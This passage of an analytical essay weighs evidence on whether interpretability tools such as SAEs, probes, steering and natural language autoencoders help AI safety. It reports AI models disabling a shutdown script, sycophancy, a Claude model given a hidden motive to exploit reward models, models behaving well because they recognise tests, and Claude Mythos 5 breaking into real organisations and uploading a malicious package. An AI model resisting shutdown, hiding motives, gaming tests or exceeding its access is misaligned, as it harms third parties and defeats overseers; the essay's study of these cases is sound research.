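Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had suggested that SAEs might be good for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with other methods on 500 concepts at each of four places: two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The researchers steered a model towards a concept while it answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

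score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a model gets no credit for writing about bridges when asked for a recipe. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tell the model to include the concept, or ask a model whether a text contains it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
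| LoRA | Fine-tune a small number of added parameters | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction that can both detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Use the feature whose label gives the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Use the direction that best separates labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
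| Word counts | Classify a text by the words in it | 0.914 | – |

The SAEs were worse at detecting concepts than even a classifier that only counts words, largely because of problems with the feature labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAEs' detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

Ordinary probes, which had easily beaten SAEs elsewhere, were even worse than SAEs at steering. A direction that tracks a concept very accurately may not make the model write about it. ReFT-r1, which Wu's team introduced alongside the benchmark, did far better than either. At the earlier layer of the smaller model, it scored 0.633, not far below prompting at 0.698. So methods that use a model's internals can compete with simpler ones, at least when researchers have labelled examples and train directly for the task.

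SAEs have improved on these results since. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it, and found that few do both. When they turned up a feature that responded to the word "primary", the model eventually just repeated "school". A feature for hair gave them a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. To find the second kind, they turned up each feature while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and checked whether related words became more likely. They then threw out the features that failed. On the larger Gemma model, the scores were:

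| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues tested it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the later study, before filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the later study, after filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering accounts for less of the improvement than these totals suggest. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the gain over the original result came before Arad and colleagues filtered any features. The final score also averages only the features that passed the filter, so it is little help to a developer who needs a concept whose feature failed.

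In the main rerun of 2026, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the usual machine-written labels by comparing when each feature was active with the tags people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, features from several sites steered about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

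This is good evidence that the original test underrated SAEs, mostly because of poor labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen began with features that matched a tag well, so they did not test whether an SAE has a good feature for whatever concept a developer needs. They also call steering a kind of "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in products than in research. When they steered the model towards China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing.

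SAE steering also still requires researchers to find the right strength for each feature by trial and error. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict from the SAE's dictionary which features would need stronger steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it. It suggests also looking for features close to the direction of an ordinary probe, so SAE users may still need to train a probe, the simpler tool.

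Prompting is hard to beat on this benchmark because developers train models to follow instructions, and mentioning a topic is an easy one. Steering matters more to safety when instructions cannot reliably control a behaviour, such as a model's tendency to act differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic steered against that tendency, SAE features did no better than a direction computed from contrasting prompts.

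### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers may also want a model to forget how to make biological weapons without losing its knowledge of ordinary biology. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to do this in two small Gemma models. They looked for SAE features that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on safe ones, and set these features to a negative value whenever they became active. Setting them to zero had no useful effect.

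Farrell and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model by changing its features, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for that knowledge. Changing a single feature could make the model fail some of the questions with few side effects outside biology. To remove several topics, they had to change several features at once, which damaged other knowledge as much as an existing fine-tuning method did, or more.

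*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified version of the technique preserves safe knowledge better than both the original and the fine-tuning method. But a model that scores lower on multiple-choice questions may still have the knowledge it was meant to unlearn, as Shone and Dunlap's results for other unlearning methods suggest.

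### Why better reconstructions did not help

Researchers kept improving SAEs between 2023 and 2025, mostly by making their reconstructions more accurate for a given number of active features. A common measure is the "loss recovered". Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue and measure its error in predicting the next token:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

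Here L_model is the normal model's error, L_SAE is its error with the SAE inserted, and L_zero is its error with the layer's activations set to zero. If the three errors are 2, 3 and 13, the SAE recovers 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. An increase in error from 2 to 3 is very large for a language model, and the percentage looks high only because setting the activations to zero does far more damage.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed a more revealing comparison, based on how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer usually left a model performing as if it had received less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its training compute. The best result he knew of was for GPT-4, which performed as if it had received about a tenth of its training compute when an SAE with 16 million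 features was inserted. Researchers studying a whole circuit would have to insert SAEs at several layers and might lose even more performance.

The conversion into compute is rough because the curve relating training to error is hard to estimate. A large loss also doesn't rule out every use. An SAE could miss most of the grammar a model has learned and still have a good feature for threats. But a figure of "91% recovered" is far from showing that we understand 91% of the model.

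Another reason reconstruction is a poor guide is that even a perfect score wouldn't show that the features correspond to anything a person wants to detect or change. A model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, and researchers built SAEs because those neurons were hard to interpret.

The practical tests support this. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs made slightly better probes, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team concluded that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. More recent results for unlearning are similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists SAEs that recovered 94% to 99% of the loss but scored below 0.1 out of 1 on unlearning. One that recovered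 98.4% scored 0.006, while one that recovered 96.9% scored 0.090.

### Two problems that needed no circuits

A simple method was enough when Google DeepMind's team investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and had to run a command to get each new one. It received a warning that running the command again would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. The model could see the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

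The researchers wanted to know whether this behaviour, which looks like a model protecting itself, had an innocent explanation. They started by reading the model's chain of thought, because white-box tools were hard to run on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It showed fairly clearly that Gemini had conflicting instructions to finish the maths and to accept shutdown, and sometimes gave priority to the maths. The team tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, so the team investigated no further.

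The explanation did not cover every model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team could not study those models' internals and could only speculate that training on coding had made them treat the script as a puzzle to solve.

Potts, who also worked on AxBench, cites GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's answers. OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis, then fixed them by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit for sycophancy or got a warning from the model's activations. Potts would have been convinced that interpretability could serve safety if it had played a meaningful part in this case, and wrote in August 2025 that there was still no success story.

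Both cases support trying simple methods first, but they are weaker evidence about the problems safety researchers fear most, such as a model trying to deceive its developers. Such a model would not flatter people openly, as GPT-4o did, or write down why it had disabled the script, as Gemini did.

### Do probes count as interpretability?

Defenders can point out that probes and difference-in-means steering also use a model's internals, so the tests may show only that one kind of interpretability performed worse than another.

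Marks disagrees, although he works in the field. He counts a probe as ordinary machine learning if researchers use it only to classify inputs and never examine the direction it has learned. He therefore thinks that when such a probe beats an SAE, people should become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, not just about SAEs. He makes an exception when researchers study what the probe responds to, because they are then trying to understand the model.

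What a method needs matters more to a funder than what it is called. Probes need access to activations, good labelled data and people who can test them against new kinds of attack, and the DeepMind result is a strong reason to pay for all of these. But probes don't need a dictionary of millions of features or a map of any circuit. Their success therefore supports funding work on models' internals, but not most of the work the field had been spending money on.

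Another defence, from Potts, is that analysis can improve models, as the discovery of register tokens did. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Researchers found that some of these models were using patches of plain background as scratch space, which spoiled the models' record of what was in those parts of the image. Giving the models a few blank tokens, called registers, to use instead largely fixed this. Potts also says that long study of attention, including the odd tendency of some attention heads to focus on meaningless tokens, has led to several fundamental improvements.

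The register example is a good answer to the claim that analysis never leads to anything, but it doesn't help much with the objection about safety. Potts says that safety gains so far seem to have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training by rules of thumb and designing the surrounding software well.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A probe can only find something that people have already thought of and labelled. SAEs need no labels, so their best use may be to suggest things that nobody had thought to check. The question-mark feature is one example. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the flaw in their data with ordinary probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. They add that an SAE for a small open model could help people find such flaws before they use the data with a larger model that has no SAE, which would cost much less than training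 an SAE for the larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In one, an SAE feature that was good at telling ChatGPT text from human text mostly responded to full stops. The ChatGPT samples were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

The other discovery was that some labels were wrong in a widely used dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar often conflicted with the labels, and in many of those cases the feature was right. A vote among three language models contradicted 25% of the labels on 1,000 of the sentences. People had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so the models may have been too strict. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature was considerably more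 accurate than an ordinary probe.

The team then found that simpler methods could reveal both flaws. An ordinary probe also picked out many of the mislabeled ungrammatical sentences. When the researchers ran another probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the case for SAEs, but perhaps not by much, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction to examine, which may mix several patterns. An SAE can separate those patterns and often comes with ready-made labels.

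DeepMind's team accepts that SAEs have done best at discovery. But in 2025 it doubted that they would transform the field, and thought interpretability researchers had probably invested too much in them. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Tools for generating guesses are useful, but a laboratory needs only a few good ones and has to check the guesses by other means.

### When models write down less

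The chain of thought has been the strongest simple competitor to interpretability, but the findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest it is getting weaker. Losing it would make cases like the Gemini one harder to investigate. If the model had weighed its two instructions without writing out its reasoning, the researchers could still have changed the prompt, but they would have had to guess which change to try. With a more complicated motive, they might have guessed wrong for a long time or settled on an innocent explanation that happened to fit.

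Methods that read activations become more valuable when models write down less of their reasoning, but this doesn't automatically favour SAEs or circuits over probes, because a developer could simply train more probes. Probes need labelled examples, though, and these can be hard to get. Researchers can collect harmful and harmless requests because people can tell them apart. It is much harder to collect examples that separate a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks its user believes. The two give the same answer whenever the user is right, so people can label the examples that distinguish them only if they can tell when the user is wrong.

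Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in problems like this one, where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. He attributes only about 35% of the value to discovering problems nobody expected. In one experiment, he and his colleagues started with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They read descriptions of the SAE features it used and switched off those related to gender. This reduced the bias without any examples labelled by gender.

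Even here, researchers later found that a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the biographies, gave much of the benefit. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and that he should be less confident the method will work on harder ones. He still thinks almost no other technique could attempt the harder ones, because deleting words works only if the problem lies in specific words. Another researcher doubted that such cases would come up much in practice, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

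Nobody has tested this properly. A funder could do so by choosing a bias that no list of words can remove, then giving one team SAEs and another team the same budget to collect data. If the second team kept doing better, there would be little practical reason to use SAEs except to suggest what to investigate.

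## Has it helped developers check their own models?

Benchmarks can underrate a method, because a developer checking a model before release, or trying to explain why it misbehaved, may have no idea what is wrong. Anthropic has published several such cases, which are the best evidence that studying models' internals has practical uses. Its researchers usually also had the models' answers and written reasoning, and sometimes their training data, so studying internals deserves credit only for what it revealed beyond these sources.

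### A model with a planted motive

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that they had given a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive and challenged four teams to find it.

The motive involved reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model imitates human judgements and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, and generated documents claiming that reward models make them. They trained the chatbot on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to hide its reasons. It also began to exploit the other five, although the second stage of training had not rewarded this. This is good evidence that the chatbot had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate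 habits.

Three teams received the model's parameters and its training data, but one of them agreed not to use SAEs. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the largest set of training data were fictional documents about reward models. Once a team found one of these documents, the rest of the task was easy, so the researchers measured how long it took to find one.

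| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters, data and SAEs | Looked up which SAE features were active on a sentence about concerning behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters, data and SAEs | Listed odd behaviours and followed the SAE features connected with them | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and data, no SAEs | Got the model to reveal telltale keywords, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
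| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1's time of 90 minutes is less impressive than it looks, because it was the time of the quickest member of a larger group. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs. One member, working from New York, found the documents before most of the others, in California, were awake, and the organisers then made that person a separate team. The rest of the group took longer than the team without SAEs. With so few people involved, neither comparison is strong evidence.

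Team 3 got its keywords by supplying the start of the model's answer, including the words "I should remember not to mention", and letting the model continue. The model had practised resisting tricks like this during training. Even so, when the researchers tested one such opening later, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the kind of training that uses them. (Team 3 actually reached the documents a little sooner, through a fictional person's name that happened to recur in the data, but it was about to search for "reward model" anyway.)

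The organisers also found a simple substitute for Team 1's method. The Team 1 researcher had given the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and had read through almost 200 of the most active features before finding one about reward models' mistakes. The organisers later entered the same sentence into a search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the fictional documents came up 20th. The search tool ran on a small open model and didn't use the model under investigation, so the result can't have come from that model's hidden knowledge. The SAE may also have only matched one text about AI with another.

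SAEs succeeded in some cases where the search tool failed. If an auditor had only a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, with no mention of AI, a search for similar texts usually missed the fictional documents, but SAE features could still connect the conversation to them. Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Of the SAE's million features, 83 were active on more than 90% of these markers in ordinary chats, and two of the 83 were about reward models' mistakes. An auditor could read through 83 features without knowing what to look for. But the researchers thought of this check only after noticing that one of those features kept appearing there, so nobody knows whether an auditor in the real game would have tried it.

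The three wins therefore came mostly from access to the training data. SAEs made that data easier to search and, in a few cases, revealed a connection that a text search would have missed. A real model's training data may not include documents that spell out its motive, in which case neither SAEs nor text search would work as well.

Nanda, commenting on the announcement by Marks and colleagues, called such games one of the best tests so far of how useful different techniques are. Researchers have since made these tests easier to repeat. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the model for anyone to study. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers then had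 an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools.

The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. These tools need only the model's answers, so this result supports the critics. The benchmark also showed that models were easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents rather than from examples. The model in the original game had learned from both, but auditors discovered its behaviour through the documents, so that game was probably easier than a real audit.

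Writing more prompts is a good way to find a behaviour that the right prompt will trigger, but it is much less useful when a model behaves well because it detects that the prompts are tests.

### Steering a model away from recognising tests

Anthropic faced this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. One of its tests puts a model in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of improper payments. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

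The model's answers were thus enough to show that it recognised tests. They could not show what it would have done otherwise. To find out, the researchers wrote pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said that the Assistant was an AI undergoing testing, and the second said that it was having a conversation with a user. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one from the other:

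v = a(testing) − a(conversation)

Then they ran the scenarios again, subtracting a multiple of v, chosen by trial and error, from the activations at every token.

They tried this with four directions from pairs of prompts and ten from SAE features, including one for "fake or suspicious content". All 14 made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, it misbehaved in 0% to 5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Disturbing a model's activations in any direction might make it misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features, none of which led to any misbehaviour.

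In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not say that it suspected a test. When the researchers steered it against the "testing" direction, it deleted the files. The refusal may therefore have depended partly on an unstated suspicion of being tested, which testers could not have found by reading transcripts. Another explanation Anthropic offers is that steering slightly damaged the model's reasoning.

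The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, which tends to exaggerate the effect, and it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. It could also be too low, because steering may not have removed the model's suspicion entirely. On a test about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering. On a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. As Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* pointed out, the steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so some of the improvement was real.

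This case is arguably the safety success story that Potts had not yet found in August 2025, but it did not depend on reverse engineering. SAE features did no better than the pairs of prompts, which take a few minutes to write. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the field's ambitious reverse engineering had been useless in this case.

SAEs did help to show how the suspicion had developed. The researchers compared which features were active early in training with which were active at the end. On several tests of misbehaviour, some of the largest increases were in features for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text. But they also found signs of the same change without using SAEs or activations. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between the old and new models' scores:

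amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 1, Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, and α is 1, the amplified score is 5. The amplified model said more often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, and often said so sooner. So comparing SAE features mostly added detail, while steering provided evidence that the other methods could not.

### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, are a more elaborate way to look for suspicions that a model doesn't state. Both parts of each autoencoder start as copies of the model under study.

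The first copy is the verbaliser. Its prompt asks it to describe an activation and has a slot for one, where the representation of a word would normally go. The researchers insert an activation, h, and the verbaliser writes a description, z. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces its best guess at the original activation, ĥ. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

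L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors because the correct answer is known, but the verbaliser has to learn by trial and error. In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write those that gave the reconstructor the best results.

Because the formula doesn't require readable descriptions, the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training the verbaliser to produce ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised it for drifting too far from readable language. They measured the result with

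score = 1 − L / V

where V is the error from guessing the average activation every time. The summaries alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions therefore still miss 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

These descriptions can also include things that are made up. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description of the rabbit rhyme from the circuit-tracing research refers to a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. The themes are usually more accurate than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's thoughts is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

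Researchers can sometimes test a description by changing it. The verbaliser's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, like the earlier Claude model, was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes clumsily. This is decent evidence that the original description reflected a real plan.

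Researchers put the tool to more practical use when they audited Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Testers could see this without the tool, but not why it happened. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A search of the data for mismatched languages might have found the same fault, but someone would have had to think of running it.

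The researchers also used the tool to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In a test of whether it would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

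Nobody can check these percentages against what the model really "believed". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became rarer when they rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic, as one would expect if the tool works. However, the verbaliser is a capable language model. If an activation contains enough details of an artificial scenario, the verbaliser might itself infer that the scenario is a test, and the signs would then also become rarer as the scenarios became more realistic. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence on this point because it changed what the model did.

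The tool's best result came from the model with the planted motive. This time the auditor was an AI agent with no access to the data that had taught the model its motive. The agent identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool, compared with less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In the original game, the human team without the training data had failed after more than 70 hours of work.

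This is an advantage for a method that reads internals, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeded in 13% of attempts and the attempts were independent, a developer who ran it 20 times would have a 94% chance of getting the right answer at least once, but would then have to pick it out from about 17 wrong ones.

The tool also requires a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring. It is better suited to investigating a small number of suspicious moments.

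### What internals added after real break-ins

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Two of the three models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic at first largely accepted that they believed this.

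In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew that explanation. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

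Most of the support for this conclusion came from behavioural experiments. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

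Internal evidence hinted that the model may have had doubts it did not write down. Its reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the environment was real. A simpler tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it detected words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

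The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model about its situation. In 4% of the answers claiming that everything was harmless and simulated, the tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalising, or building a case for continuing. Anthropic notes that the tool may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless.

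The evidence on a second model, which Anthropic has not released, was no firmer. The descriptions mentioned rationalising in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said that it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They did not reliably mention it when the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but there may have been very few such answers. Only 15 of the model's refusals in that experiment ended without it carrying on, and at a rate of about 5%, one would expect fewer than one mention of rationalising among 15 answers.

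Anthropic calls all this evidence weakly suggestive and puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. Its most advanced tools helped only modestly with the kind of problem they are supposed to help with. They gave the investigators a partly independent check on a model whose own account was unreliable, but the conclusion would have been much the same without them.

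Simpler tools look more useful for stopping such incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because the monitored model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the researchers removed that reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results, a change that required no access to activations.

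Probes would also have detected the hacking. Anthropic ran the probe classifiers from its safeguards against hacking on the three original transcripts, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each. A single flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic does not use these probes in such tests because they detect hacking in general and would have blocked the authorised exercise too. OpenAI's internal monitoring also includes activation probes.

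### How much of the credit is mechanistic?

None of these successes required tracing a complete circuit. Researchers did use attribution graphs, the diagrams from Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, to check some of the verbaliser's claims about Opus 4.6. That was useful support, but a small contribution from a kind of research that has received so much of the field's effort. Probes and differences between prompts were more useful in practice, and both are simple enough to use without any theory of how the network computes.

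Defenders can reply that the field also trained the people who did this work. Several of the researchers behind the natural language autoencoders, including Lindsey, Ameisen and Batson, had earlier worked on circuit tracing. Nanda thinks interpretability researchers are unusually good at working with activations and at investigating strange behaviour without fooling themselves, whatever tools they use. This is plausible, and it means counting which tools succeeded will understate what the earlier research contributed. But this is a better argument for employing these researchers on practical problems than for training more people to reverse-engineer networks.

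Nanda points out that the work on Sonnet 4.5 became possible only recently, because earlier models were much worse at recognising tests. There was less to find before 2025, so the lack of such successes then is weaker evidence against studying internals than it seems. Past results may also understate how useful these methods will be on later models.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the tools, trained the models and chose which cases to publish. Outsiders rarely get an unreleased model, its activations and its training data together, but they can use the public copy of the model from the auditing game, the 56 models from AuditBench, and versions of the natural language autoencoder for several open models. Marks and colleagues wanted more blind experiments before drawing firm conclusions about practical value. A donor could pay for blind contests in which some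 auditors can inspect the model's internals and others spend the same budget on prompts and data searches. The most informative contests would use models whose motives are never stated in their training data, so that auditors could not find the answer with a text search.

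## Can it mature before very capable AI arrives?

Someone can admire mechanistic interpretability and still not fund it, because they expect the results to come too late. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that could cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years.
2. Researchers will need longer than that to understand such systems fully.
3. Research that is unfinished when dangerous AI arrives will do little to make it safe.
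4. Money and researchers should therefore go to methods that can be ready in time.

This objection is only about timing. A person who accepts all of it could still think interpretability would be the best approach if AI were advancing slowly. Defenders have four replies, which dispute different parts of the argument:

| Reply | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Partial understanding is useful straight away | That unfinished research does little good |
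| Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so some slow projects are a sensible hedge | That funders should plan only for the early dates |
| Governments and companies could slow AI down | That the arrival date is fixed |
| AI systems could do much of the research | That full understanding has to take longer |

### The dates on both sides

In April 2025, Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035), meaning a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. But he warned in the same essay that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He concluded that many more people should work on interpretability. A critic could use the same dates to argue that interpretability will probably mature too late.

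Anthropic's nearer target, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, looks out of reach. An AI auditor equipped with natural language autoencoders missed a planted motive in most of its attempts, and Anthropic called its internal evidence about the Mythos 5 break-in only weakly suggestive. These were hard cases, and nobody has the full list of a model's problems needed to define "most". Even so, tools that miss a planted problem this often are not close to reliable.

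In February 2026, Anthropic also set a more modest goal with a firmer date. It committed to using interpretability in its alignment assessments by October 1 to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its old safety targets, the company had high confidence in the rest of the assessment work but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. One concern was that it might not finish applying the tools to a new model before the model's release.

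Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence. It did not say whether this evidence went beyond what behavioural tests had found, although the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 arguably did so a year earlier. The company had also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. Retiring the goal does not mean that Anthropic missed it, but outsiders no longer have a date to check, because the public version of the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has dated goals for security, misuse and policy but none for interpretability.

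Forecasts put very capable AI only a few years away. The same roadmap calls it plausible that Anthropic's systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar than Hassabis's AGI.

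METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated how fast AI is improving, but not when very capable AI will arrive. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

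Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, but the case against interpretability depends only on a serious chance of dangerous AI within a few years, and that would be hard to deny now.

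### Five doublings in eighteen months

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is d months, then after t months the horizon has grown by a factor of

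2^(t/d)

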